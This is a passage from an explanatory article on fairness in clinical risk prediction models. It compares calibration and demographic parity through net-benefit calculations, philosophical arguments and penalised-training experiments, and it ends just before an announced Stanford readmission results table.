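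A score should also do better than treating nobody or treating everybody, since neither requires a score. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0. At this threshold, treating everybody has a net benefit of 0 in group A and 0.111 in group B. Hoessly shows that using a score beats treating nobody when the outcome rate among flagged patients is above the threshold, and beats treating everybody when the outcome rate among unflagged patients is below it.

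Miscalibration can give a model a lower net benefit than treating everybody or treating nobody. In *Calibration of risk prediction models*, Van Calster and Vickers simulated large populations with outcome rates of 1%, 20% and 70%, then distorted the correct risks in several ways, all of which reduced net benefit. Underestimated risks sometimes did worse than treating everybody when the threshold was below the outcome rate, and overestimated risks sometimes did worse than treating nobody when the threshold was above it. Net benefit fell less when the threshold was close to the outcome rate or the model ranked patients well.

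The same error can therefore hurt one group more than another. If a model divided every risk in the running example by four, patients at 30% would get a score of 7.5%. Doctors would then treat nobody, and net benefit would fall to zero in both groups. In group A that is no worse than treating everybody, but in group B it is 0.111 worse.

An error in predicted risk also matters more when it moves a patient across the treatment threshold. If the threshold is 10%, a patient whose 12% risk is predicted as 8% goes untreated, but one whose 60% risk is predicted as 40% is still treated. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* finds that net benefit is especially sensitive to miscalibration near the threshold. A hospital using predictions for a single treatment should therefore check calibration most carefully near that treatment's threshold, in each group.

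### What parity costs in the running example

Suppose the hospital uses the group-specific thresholds described earlier to flag 40% of each group. It still treats 800 patients, but 200 treatments go to people at 5% risk in group A instead of people at 30% risk in group B.

| | Treat at 10% risk | Flag 40% of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Treated in A | 200 | 400 |
| Treated in B | 600 | 400 |
| Events prevented in A | 15 | 17.5 |
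| Events prevented in B | 45 | 30 |
| Events prevented in total | 60 | 47.5 |
| Net benefit in A | 0.044 | 0.033 |
| Net benefit in B | 0.133 | 0.089 |

The same number of treatments now prevents 12.5 fewer events. Both groups are worse off, even though twice as many members of group A get the drug. Among the 200 extra patients treated in group A, the drug prevents 2.5 events, but its side effects do as much harm as 5 events. In group B, the unflagged patients now have an average risk of 13%, which is above the threshold. By Hoessly's rule, doctors would serve group B better by ignoring the score and treating everybody.

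Flagging 60% of each group would do less harm, if the hospital can provide 1,200 treatments. Group B would get the same treatment as under the 10% threshold, and only group A would be worse off, with its net benefit falling to 0.022. Any common flag rate causes some loss, because the best rate is 20% for group A and 60% for group B.

One might reply that some loss is acceptable if it makes the groups more equal. Net benefit cannot settle this, because it measures what treatment adds and not how healthy people are. Group B has the higher net benefit in the table, yet it is the sicker group. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, address this by putting the base rate back into the formula:

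Subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × net benefit

A value of 1 means that the outcome places no burden on the group. The factor λ is the value of treating someone who would otherwise have the outcome, relative to the value of that person never being at risk of it. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest using the relative risk reduction for λ. In the running example, the exact value of λ, after accounting for side effects, is 0.225.

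| Subgroup net benefit | Treat nobody | Treat at 10% risk | Flag 40% of each | Flag 60% of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.900 | 0.910 | 0.908 | 0.905 |
| Group B | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.820 | 0.830 |
| Gap | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.088 | 0.075 |

Treating at a 10% risk threshold narrows the health gap because the sicker group has more to gain. Flagging 40% of each group widens the gap again. Flagging 60% of each group makes it smaller, but only by harming group A without helping anyone in group B.

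Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found something similar in real data. They used records of 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, to predict type 2 diabetes within five years and decide who should join a lifestyle programme. Using a model that included ethnicity, with a 15% risk threshold, benefited every ethnic group and narrowed the gap between white and Asian participants by 48 per 10,000 on this measure. Enrolling a random 5% of people, which gives equal flag rates, narrowed the gap by 25 per 10,000 but left both groups worse off than having no programme, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean a better policy. This comparison doesn't show how a carefully designed parity rule would perform, because random enrolment is about the crudest way to achieve parity.

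### When benefits or harms differ between groups

These calculations assume that the recorded outcome is equally accurate in every group, that the hospital can treat everyone above the threshold, and that treatment has the same benefits and harms in every group. Pfohl and colleagues state these assumptions before using net benefit to compare models for statin treatment. Analysts cannot detect label bias from net benefit, because they calculate net benefit from the same flawed records.

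The best threshold depends on how effective the drug is. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug with a 1% risk of a side effect as serious as the heart attack it is meant to prevent. The threshold should be 10% if the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, and 5% if it prevents 20%.

In the running example, suppose the drug prevented 60% of events in group A but still 25% in group B. The threshold for group A would fall to 0.025 / 0.6, or about 4%, and doctors should treat all 1,000 of its members. The best flag rates would then be 100% in A and 60% in B, the reverse of the original pattern. A single threshold would be wrong here even with perfectly calibrated scores, and equal flag rates would also be wrong.

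The statin guideline that Foryciarz examined is based on the assumption that the relative risk reduction is similar across patient groups. This assumption may be reasonable for many drugs, but it needs evidence from trials, because a risk score does not measure how well a treatment works.

Patients' preferences affect the threshold in a similar way. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply it by the weight a patient gives to the treatment's harms relative to the outcome. A patient who gives the harms twice the weight used in the standard calculation should have a threshold of 20% instead of 10%. At four times the weight, the threshold would be 40%, and nobody in the running example would want the drug.

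If such preferences differed on average between groups, the best flag rates would differ even if the groups had equal risk. But an average is a poor guide to what one patient wants. Vickers and colleagues contrast a younger man with children at school, who wants to catch any lethal cancer early, with a patient who dislikes invasive procedures. Both could belong to the same group. Asking the patient seems better than assigning a threshold by ethnicity or sex, but it works only if the risk the doctor quotes is accurate for that patient. When preferences vary or nobody knows the right threshold, analysts can plot net benefit across a plausible range of thresholds, which gives a "decision curve".

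The threshold also works only if each patient's treatment can be judged separately. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that this condition fails when the value of treating one person depends on who else is treated. Infectious disease is a medical example, since treating one patient may protect the people around them.

### When there are too few places

When a hospital does not have enough beds, scans or staff for everyone above the threshold, it has to leave out some patients who would benefit. If treatment has the same proportional effect and the same harms for everyone, treating the patients at highest risk does the most good in total.

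When places are limited, parity can lead to a much smaller loss of benefit. Suppose the hospital in the running example has only 400 places. There are 800 patients at 30% risk, and treating any 400 of them would prevent 30 events, the most possible with 400 places. The hospital could therefore take 200 from each group, giving a flag rate of 20% in both, without preventing fewer events. With 600 places, taking 300 from each group would prevent about 39 events instead of 45, because group A has only 200 patients at 30% risk.

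The first result depends on many patients having identical risks. With finely graded scores, equal flag rates would usually reduce the benefit of treatment even at 400 places. But replacing a patient just above the cut-off with one just below it reduces that benefit only slightly, so a hospital short of places has more room to consider other goals.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues modelled lung cancer screening using data from 480,488 people in UK Biobank. With no limit on scans, helping the most deprived fifth did not conflict with helping the whole population, because the best policy for each group was also the best overall. They then capped scans at 3% of the population and varied the thresholds. Among the policies that could not be improved on both counts at once, overall benefit varied by 0.8 per 10,000, while benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. With a 1% cap, the figures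 were 0.7 and 2.8. Giving priority to the most deprived people would therefore have reduced overall benefit very little.

This is a reason to depart from a single threshold, but hardly a reason to adopt demographic parity. The most deprived fifth also had the most lung cancer, so giving them more of the scans would probably widen the gap in flag rates. Calculating net benefit cannot settle the moral question of whether a health service should accept a lower total benefit to help the worst-off.

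Scarce places should also go to the patients who would benefit most, who may not be those at highest risk. Suppose a clinic has 200 places and could fill them with either of two groups. Patients with advanced disease have a 30% risk of dying, and treatment would prevent a tenth of their deaths. Patients with early disease have a 20% risk, and treatment would prevent a quarter of their deaths. Treating the first group would save 6 lives, and treating the second would save 10. Selecting the patients at highest risk would give the places to the first group, even if the risk score were perfectly calibrated.

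The case managers at University of Chicago Medicine raised the same issue. A prediction of which patients could go home soonest doesn't estimate how many hospital days a case manager would save. Some models do predict how much treatment would reduce risk, and Vickers and colleagues note that there is a separate version of decision curve analysis for them. When the benefit varies a lot between patients, the predicted risk reduction should be calibrated in each group.

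### Calibrated scores that cannot tell patients apart

Even when risk is the right quantity, a calibrated score can lead to poor treatment decisions for a group. Suppose a model gives members of group A their individual risks but gives everyone in group B a score of 20%, the group's average. The model is still calibrated in both groups. But at a threshold of 25%, doctors will treat the 200 patients at 30% risk in group A and none of the 600 patients at that risk in group B. Group B's net benefit at this threshold is zero, compared with 0.040 if its members had received individual scores.

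At a threshold of 10%, doctors would make the opposite mistake and treat all of group B, including 400 patients at 5% risk. Net benefit would be 0.111 instead of 0.133.

Corbett-Davies and Goel compare a calibrated score that leaves out useful predictors to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. A bank that judged applicants only by neighbourhood could have calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy members of a minority who live in high-risk areas. Developers can cause the same problem unintentionally by leaving out such predictors. A clinical model could fail a group in the same way if its inputs contain little information about which members of that group are ill.

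Calibration provides some protection. The average score for group B does exactly as well as the better of the two simple policies at each threshold, which is treating nobody at 25% and treating everybody at 10%. In their simulations, Van Calster and Vickers found that risks too close to the base rate reduced net benefit but never made a score worse than either policy. To do better than these policies, though, a score has to separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

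The ability to rank patients by risk is called discrimination, a statistical term that here has nothing to do with prejudice. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher score than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and assigning everyone the same score results in an AUC of 0.5. In group B, replacing individual risks with the group average lowers the AUC from 0.69 to 0.50.

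Developers need to report the AUC for each group. Across all 2,000 patients, the same change lowers the AUC only from 0.74 to 0.68. A reader might think the model is slightly weaker, when it has become useless for ranking half the patients.

Discrimination cannot replace calibration either. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves the AUC unchanged, because the ranking is the same, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and probably decline a biopsy. Differences in AUC between groups also need careful interpretation, because they can arise from the mix of patients alone. In the running example, the AUC is 0.72 in group A and 0.69 in group B even when every predicted risk is exactly correct.

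*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) recommends accompanying calibration metrics with measures of discrimination and a calibration plot for each subgroup. It identifies 63 fairness metrics in the literature on clinical prediction. Only one, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model would do patients more good than harm.

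## Moral arguments for and against each criterion

A policy can have a high net benefit and still treat someone unfairly, so decision analysis does not settle which criterion a model should meet. Philosophers have instead asked what people can fairly demand of a prediction. Neither criterion works as a rule for every situation. The philosophical case for calibration is strongest when people use a score to make choices about their own lives. The case for demographic parity is strongest when groups have equal needs and there is not enough help for everyone, and parity also becomes more attractive when being flagged burdens the patient.

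### Equal scores and equal risks

Kleinberg and colleagues defend calibration by pointing to what it lets a decision-maker do. Applied to a doctor, the argument is:

1. Doctors should treat patients at equal risk alike, whatever group they belong to.
2. If the same score goes with different risks in different groups, doctors can do this only by taking each patient's group into account.
3. Doctors should not have to do that.

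So the same score should go with the same risk in every group.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt, since doctors could correct a miscalibrated score by using a different threshold for each group. But few doctors who use an online calculator would know the right thresholds. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) quotes Pleiss and colleagues' warning that users would also have an incentive to mistrust such scores.

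The conclusion is also slightly weaker than calibration, because it requires only sufficiency. If a model doubled every patient's risk estimate, no group could complain that doctors had treated another group better, but every patient could complain that the estimate was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses both types of complaint, which it calls comparative and non-comparative, and leaves open whether both are about fairness. Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) suggests that fairness may require only sufficiency and that the rest of calibration is a matter of accuracy.

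### People, coins and rooms

Hedden also has a well-known argument against the rival criteria, in which 40 people each hold a biased coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person is randomly assigned a coin and one of two rooms. A predictor uses the labeled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. The table assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

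| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People who get heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Flag rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |

Hedden argues that this predictor is perfectly fair because it uses the right information about each person and ignores the rooms. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness. Hedden considers eleven criteria, including demographic parity and equal error rates. The predictor violates all of them except calibration, even though the base rates are equal.

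Hedden's argument does not depend on a fair lottery having assigned the coins. Suppose past injustice gave some people worse chances, and someone then assigned everyone to rooms at random. Hedden thinks the predictor would still not be unfair to anyone because of their room.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023), which summarises a paper Hertweck wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi, argues that the coin example does not carry over to most machine-learning predictions. A clinical score describes what happened to other people with similar records, whereas the label on a coin describes that coin. Race also differs from the rooms in the example because it affects where people live, how ill they become and what doctors record about them.

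Hedden accepts that the example is unrealistic but argues that one clear counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not always necessary. That seems right, but the example only fails to rule out calibration as a necessary criterion and does not prove that it is one. Hedden's case for calibration rests on the argument about equal scores. He also accepts that unequal flag rates can be evidence of unfairness, and that people can make unfair decisions with a fair predictor.

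### Doubts about calibration

Hu disputes the idea that calibration gives a score the same meaning for everyone. In Hu's example, everyone has a score of 8 out of 10. The outcome occurs in 80% of Black people and 80% of white people, so the scores are calibrated by race. They are also calibrated by age. But the outcome occurs in 92.5% of men, 67.5% of women, and 70% of white women aged 20. The score of Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, could therefore mean a risk of 80%, 67.5% or 70%, depending on whether she is grouped by race or age, by sex, or by all three.

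A patient belongs to many groups, and her estimated risk can depend on which one is used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration by race is a guide to a patient's own risk only if race is the right group to use, and Hu argues that defenders of calibration assume this without showing it. Testing more groups helps but cannot remove the problem, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group. For any other predictor, one could form a group from among the people it got wrong and find it miscalibrated there.

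A defender of calibration can make the smaller claim that checking it by race rules out one systematic error. A hospital that found the error in Hu's example could add sex to the model. Hu also argues that the reference class problem affects other group criteria, so the problem gives no reason to prefer demographic parity.

*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2021) argues that the answer depends on how a score affects people. It uses the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination. On this definition, leaving aside cases of hostility or contempt, discrimination means treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group, through a type of act that makes the group worse off relative to others.

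In one of their examples, Ann and Bob use a film recommendation service. Each gains 1 from a film they like, loses 1 from a film they dislike and gets 0 from not watching, so they should watch any film they have more than a 50% chance of liking. If those chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and Ann's scores are accurate, she gains 0.25 per film on average. If Bob's scores are too high, so that he watches every film he has more than a 30% chance of liking, his average gain falls to 0.21. If the service does this to men in general, it discriminates against them. Equalising the number of mistakes would not necessarily help, because a person loses 0.8 on average by watching a film they have a 10% chance of liking, but only 0.2 if the chance is 40%.

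In the other example, a judge deciding which prisoners to release on parole starts with calibrated scores but sets different thresholds for men and women to equalise the error rates. "High risk" then means something different for each sex. Loi and Heitz count only the harm to prisoners whom the judge holds unnecessarily. They conclude that neither sex is worse off and that there is therefore no discrimination.

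The harms are equal only among prisoners who would not reoffend. Suppose 90% of the women and 80% of the men would not reoffend, and the judge wrongly holds a fifth of them in each group. The judge then wrongly holds 18% of all the women and 16% of all the men. The example also leaves the underlying scores calibrated, so it supports only the narrower claim that a yes/no label need not mean the same thing in every group.

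Some patients use a risk score to make their own decisions, such as whether to take a statin, and a misleading score harms them directly. Others are subject to a rule that somebody else makes, as when a hospital allocates beds, and the hospital can adjust that rule for reasons of fairness.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2022), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that people do not usually demand calibration from human decision-makers. They would not generally accuse a hiring committee of discrimination merely because its ratings were uncalibrated between two groups, if it rated the applicants without bias. Anyone who demands calibration from algorithms should therefore explain the difference, demand it from committees too, or drop the demand. One possible explanation is that a committee's rating is only a rough ranking, whereas a patient may take a 30% risk as a literal probability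 and act on it. By that reasoning, a doctor who quotes risks from experience should meet the same standard as a risk calculator.

### Injustice as a reason for parity

One argument for parity assumes that the groups are equal in what truly matters. Friedler and colleagues called this assumption "We're all equal" in 2016, and contrasted it with "What you see is what you get", the assumption that the data measure people accurately. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, reconstruct the reasoning, which is roughly:

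1. The groups are equal in the quality that decisions should depend on.
2. The data show a difference between them that does not exist.
3. Decisions should not create a gap between groups that are really equal.

So the decisions should select both groups at the same rate.

Biased data alone do not justify equal flag rates, which can still be wrong if the groups really differ. In medicine, whether they differ is a factual question, and for many diseases they do. Hertweck and colleagues mention a genetic disease that is more common in one population because of its ancestry, and argue that spending more on check-ups for that population could be just.

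The premise is more plausible when, for example, doctors have tested one group less often, but a hospital would need evidence of patients' true health to confirm it. With that evidence, the hospital could often retrain the model on a better outcome, which would help it find the right patients within each group as well as the right number.

Some people also defend parity when the difference between groups is real, because they object to its cause, which Mitchell and colleagues call "societal bias". Hertweck and colleagues retell an example from Binns about a lender whose records show that women repay loans less often than men. The records may be misleading because lenders gave men more time to pay, or repayment may really be harder for women because they more often raise children alone. Binns thinks the lender should consider equal approval rates if the cause is unjust. More generally, *On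 the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) recommends choosing a measure according to the source of unfairness in each setting.

This argument rests on the principle that people should not lose out because of circumstances they did not choose. Luck egalitarians apply the principle very widely, regarding every inequality that people are not responsible for as unjust. The argument is stronger for loans than for medicine, because an accurate prediction denies a loan to someone whom injustice has made less able to repay but directs treatment to a patient whom injustice has made ill.

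### Treating illness with an unjust cause

Hertweck and colleagues make this point with an imaginary birth disorder. Every fetus would have the same risk in clean air, but pollution raises it, and discrimination has left more mothers from one group living near factories. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes a migraine about once a month. A test that identifies every affected fetus without error flags more pregnancies in the disadvantaged group, so it violates demographic parity.

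1. Everyone whom the test flags is better off with the treatment.
2. Everyone else is better off without it.
3. Changing any of the decisions would therefore harm someone and help nobody.

So nobody has a complaint against the unequal flag rates, even though their cause is a grave injustice.

This argument does not add up benefits across people, so nobody can object that it sacrifices some patients for others. But it assumes perfect prediction and enough treatment for everyone. A weaker version holds when prediction is imperfect. In the running example, patients at 30% risk can expect to gain from the drug and patients at 5% can expect to lose, so no one who knows their own risk has a reason to prefer equal flag rates. If the drug is scarce, the argument fails, because patients who miss out have a reason to prefer some other rule.

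Treating a disorder caused by factory pollution does not make the pollution acceptable. Hedden argues that society can often correct an injustice better by changing something other than the prediction. He compares this to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city could keep the charge for everyone and cut income tax for low earners. Similarly, a hospital could treat patients according to need while the government cleans up the factories.

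Hedden admits that the better remedy may be politically impossible and that model designers may be unable to carry it out. Changing the model may then be the best option left. But parity would be a poor substitute in this example, since it would withhold treatment from people the pollution had harmed or give treatment to people who did not need it.

### Preserving and transforming bias

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell distinguish between bias-preserving and bias-transforming criteria, and Matos and colleagues apply the distinction to clinical models. Bias-preserving criteria, such as calibration and equalised odds, compare predictions with recorded outcomes and so use the existing pattern of outcomes as the standard. Criteria that don't depend on recorded outcomes in this way, such as demographic parity, are bias-transforming.

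The argument for parity is that a developer who accepts the records as the standard also accepts the injustices that shaped them. Matos and colleagues advise developers to ask whether the recorded outcomes are an acceptable reference. It makes sense to judge the model against those outcomes if they are, but criteria that ignore them are more appropriate if, for example, the records reflect unequal access to care.

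The term "bias-preserving" can mislead, because a criterion can preserve a pattern in the records without preserving an injustice. In the running example, treating everyone above a 10% risk relies on a bias-preserving criterion, yet it narrows the health gap between the groups more than flagging 40% of each group does. When the records are accurate and treatment works, following the records sends more help to the group with more disease. The worry about preserving injustice is justified when label bias hides part of a group's illness.

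### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that many fairness measures achieve equality by "levelling down", which means making some groups or even every group worse off. The objection is an old one in political philosophy, and it applies to parity as follows:

1. Fairness cannot require a change that makes some people worse off and nobody better off.
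2. Parity sometimes requires such a change.

So fairness does not always require parity.

The running example supports the second premise, at least for group averages, because flagging 40% of each group lowers net benefit in both.

Egalitarians can challenge the first premise. Some hold that equality is valuable in itself, so levelling down is better in one respect, but they usually add that it can still be wrong overall. Others care less about the final distribution than about whether a rule reflects equal concern for everyone. That idea is attractive, but a doctor can satisfy it by giving each patient the treatment that suits their risk.

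Parity does not always involve levelling down. The hospital in the running example has only 400 places, and dividing them equally does not reduce the total. If most had previously gone to group B, some patients would lose places and others would gain them, and the question would be whether the new distribution was fairer. Matos and colleagues also mention researchers who would replace equal performance with a minimum acceptable standard for every group. This avoids the levelling-down objection because no group has to do worse for another to reach the minimum.

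### Equal shares of a scarce good

Hertweck and colleagues argue for parity using the example of drones that rescue people from floods. One group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other mostly in the suburbs. A drone is much more likely to rescue someone in the city, so a system designed to save the most lives sends most of the drones there. People in the suburbs might then have a tenth of the chance of rescue that people in the city have. They argue that everyone in danger needs help equally and nobody deserves less of it for living in a suburb, so both groups should have the same prospects of rescue, even if no injustice led them to live apart.

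Equal flag rates may not give groups equal prospects. Suppose a rescue service has 110 drones to divide between two groups of the same size, one in the city and one in the suburbs. Each drone has a 50% chance of saving a person in the city and a 5% chance in the suburbs. Sending 55 drones to each place would save about 28 people in the city and 3 in the suburbs. To save 5 in each place, the service would have to send 10 drones to the city and 100 to the suburbs. That would save 10 people in total, compared with 55 if every drone went to the city. Hertweck and colleagues do not require such an extreme split, and would accept a compromise between saving more lives and sharing the chances of rescue more equally.

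When two people have equal needs, the system in this example gives priority to the one who is easier to help. The length-of-stay model at University of Chicago Medicine also favoured patients who were easier to send home, which is why parity looked attractive there. A higher disease risk score, by contrast, usually reflects greater need. If one group has more disease than another, treating the same share of each leaves more need unmet in the group with more disease.

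### Conditional parity and base-rate tracking

Conditional demographic parity is meant to keep the idea of equal shares while allowing for differences in need. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari give a moral basis for it in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, where they argue that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have equal prospects. If illness justifies unequal treatment, equally ill patients should have the same chance of treatment in every group, but overall flag rates may differ between groups.

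The moral case for conditional parity depends mostly on which features count. If none do, the criterion is ordinary parity. If every input to the score counts, patients with the same inputs have the same score, so any single threshold meets the criterion. Kidney disease should probably count even if its cause was unjust, because it is still a reason for treatment. Past visits to a specialist probably should not, because they also reflect who could get an appointment. A hospital that claims to meet conditional parity should therefore justify each feature it counts.

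Base-rate tracking, which the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed in 2022, requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva regards it as necessary for fairness and argues that "weak calibration", which corresponds to sufficiency, is not enough. The doubled scores in the running example could support this view, because they satisfy sufficiency but average 20% and 40%, which turns a real gap of 10 points into one of 20. *Reevaluating COMPAS* found significant deviations from base-rate tracking in the COMPAS scores.

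Hedden's coin predictor satisfies base-rate tracking because the average score and the share of heads are both 50% in each room. Full calibration guarantees this, but equal average scores violate it whenever base rates differ, so base-rate tracking is not a compromise with parity. Bad scores can also satisfy it. Adding 10 percentage points to every patient's risk score would leave the gap between groups' average scores correct, but doctors using a 10% threshold would then treat everybody.

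### Fair ranking and equal detection

Petersen and colleagues separate the fairness of a score from the fairness of a ranking. They consider a score fair if it is about equally informative for every group, which they judge by calibration and measures such as the AUC. For triage, they add the rule that each group's share of places should match its share of outcomes.

This rule matches places to need more closely than parity does. In the running example, group B has two-thirds of the expected outcomes. If that group got two-thirds of the 800 places, the drug would prevent about 56 events, compared with 60 under a single risk threshold and 47.5 under parity.

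Hedden's coin predictor violates demographic parity, since it flags 12 people in room A and 10 in room B although both rooms have 10 heads. This is a reason not to require parity of predictions. Triage is different because it distributes something valuable, and a group has a fair complaint if it gets fewer places only because its illnesses are harder to predict. The best remedy would be better information about those patients, but a hospital may have to allocate its beds before it has that information.

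Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, base their criterion on John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls held that people should have equal opportunities whatever their background, and that inequalities are justified only if they benefit the least advantaged. For scarce medical resources, Wang and colleagues take this to mean that a model should identify patients with equal need equally well in every group and give priority to those in the worst condition. They argue that demographic parity breaks Rawls's second principle when event rates differ a lot between groups, because it diverts help from the sickest.

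Within each group, a calibrated score cannot put patients in completely the wrong order, because those who score 30% must have the outcome more often than those who score 5%. Critics who consider calibration inadequate because it would allow such a reversal therefore overstate the problem, although a calibrated score may still fail to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. A score could rank patients backwards if it met only the looser condition of sufficiency.

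Their measure calculates how often, in pairs of patients from different groups, the patient who has the event sooner also has the higher score. A simplified version for the running example is an AUC calculated from pairs with one patient from each group. The patient with the outcome ranks higher 87% of the time if they come from group B, but only 54% of the time if they come from group A. By this measure the model is unfair to group A, even though every predicted risk is exactly right.

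The disagreement is about what need means. Wang and colleagues define it by what later happens to the patient, which nobody knows when doctors decide whether to treat. At a 10% threshold, doctors treat 90% of the future cases in group B but 60% of those in group A, because 40 of A's 100 cases occur in patients at 5% risk. To reach 90% in group A, they would have to give the drug to 600 more low-risk patients, whom it would harm more than help on average. Equal detection can therefore also require levelling down. If need instead means a patient's current risk, a single threshold already treats patients with the same need the same way.

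Rawls was also writing about the institutions of a whole society, where the least advantaged are not necessarily the sickest. A follower of Rawls might give extra priority to patients from poor areas, whether or not this made flag rates more equal.

### When a flag is a burden

Most of these arguments assume that flagged patients get help, but some flags make doctors suspicious of them instead. A high risk score for drug misuse, for example, might lead a doctor to refuse a patient opioid painkillers or demand a urine test. Hedden notes that whether breaking a statistical criterion harms a group depends on the "payoff structure", meaning how much each correct or incorrect prediction helps or harms the person concerned and others.

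If the running example were about drug misuse, doctors using a 10% threshold would wrongly suspect 16% of the patients in group A who do not misuse drugs and 53% of those in group B. A patient at 30% risk could expect to gain from a flag that led to a statin, but a patient in pain who comes under suspicion may have nothing to gain, especially if the flag mainly protects the prescriber or other people. The argument from the birth disorder then fails, because the people whom the score flags have grounds to complain.

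Levelling down is also easier to defend here because it would make some people better off. Cutting group B's flag rate from 60% to group A's 20% would spare 280 patients who do not misuse drugs from suspicion, but miss 120 who do. Parity at a 40% flag rate would be much worse, because it would raise the number of people wrongly suspected from 560 to 610 and find 50 fewer cases.

Equal false-positive rates address the complaint more directly than equal flag rates, since the people with the strongest objection to being flagged are those who have done nothing wrong. Hedden cites a proposal by Huq (2019) to use different risk thresholds for Black and white people when deciding on coercive measures, but only for less serious, non-violent crimes. A hospital could also raise the threshold for flagging everyone, or offer flagged patients addiction treatment instead of refusing them pain relief.

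Calibration is still important for burdensome flags, because inflated scores would cast suspicion on more people. But the records used for calibration may be especially unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues point out that if police are more likely to arrest members of one group after a crime, that group will look more criminal in the data whatever its true crime rate. Similarly, if doctors test one group for drugs more often, they will record more misuse in that group. A score calibrated to those records would lead doctors to test that group even more often.

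## Experiments that impose fairness constraints on clinical models

The proof shows that parity and calibration conflict when base rates differ, but not how much moving towards parity would worsen a real model's performance. Researchers have tried to measure this by training models on old health records, with and without a fairness constraint, and comparing the results. The harm from imposing parity ranged from almost none to a serious loss of calibration, and it was easy to miss because overall accuracy often barely changed. Two well-known experiments on statins tested equalised odds instead of parity, so they provide only indirect evidence about parity.

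### How penalised training works

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average loss, a measure of how far the scores are from the outcomes. Penalised training adds a second term for the difference between groups and looks for the smallest total:

Total = average loss + w × difference between groups' scores

The developer chooses the weight w. When w is zero, the model is trained as usual. As w grows, training brings the groups closer together, but the model fits the data less well.

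The simplest penalty compares average scores. It takes the difference between each group's mean score and the overall mean, squares it and adds up the results. In the running example the means are 10% and 20% and the overall mean is 15%, so the penalty is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between score and outcome, and the model knows each patient's group. The cheapest way to raise group A's mean by d and lower group B's by d is to shift every score in the group by that amount, which adds d² to the average loss. Training then chooses d to minimise:

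d² + w × 2 × (0.05 − d)²

The solution is d = 0.1w / (1 + 2w).

| Weight w | Mean score in A | Mean score in B | Calibration error in each group | Flag rates at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 0 | 20% and 60% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 17.5% | 2.5 points | 20% and 60% |
| 10 | 14.8% | 15.2% | 4.8 points | 20% and 60% |

The scores become less and less calibrated, but nobody's treatment changes. Even at a weight of 10, the low-risk patients in group A score 9.8%, just under the threshold, and the high-risk patients in group B score 25.2%, well above it. A penalty on average scores can therefore damage calibration without making flag rates more equal.

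A stricter penalty compares the groups' whole score distributions. One common choice, the maximum mean discrepancy, is zero when two scores from different groups are, on average, as similar as two scores from the same group, which happens only if the distributions match. A heavy penalty of this kind pushes the model towards something like quantile matching, which equalises flag rates at every threshold.

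### A test on three databases

In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) applied penalised training to neural networks that predicted hospital patients' outcomes. They used 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute.

| Database | Patients | Outcomes | Attributes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
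| Stanford hospital records | 198,644 | Death in hospital, stay of a week or more, readmission within 30 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age | 9 |
| American insurance claims | 8,074,571 | Stay of a week or more, readmission within 30 days | Sex, age | 4 |
| Intensive care records from Boston | 26,170 | Death in intensive care, death in hospital, intensive care for over 3 days, intensive care for over 7 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age | 12 |

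For each combination, they tried six penalties, two for each of three criteria: demographic parity, equalised odds, and equal opportunity, which requires only the true-positive rates to be equal. One penalty in each pair compared average scores and the other compared whole distributions. They gave each penalty ten weights, from 0.001 to 10, which makes 1,500 penalised settings in all. With the Stanford and intensive care data, they also trained ten versions of each model on different subsets of patients and averaged the results.

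Two design details affect how to read the findings. The inputs included race (where recorded), sex and age, so the models could adjust a patient's score according to their group. The penalties compared the logarithms of the scores, so a gap between 1% and 2% counted as much as a gap between 10% and 20%.

### Readmission at Stanford

The most detailed results are for 30-day readmission at Stanford. The table shows the model's results before any penalty. The last column is the average amount by which predicted risk exceeded observed risk.

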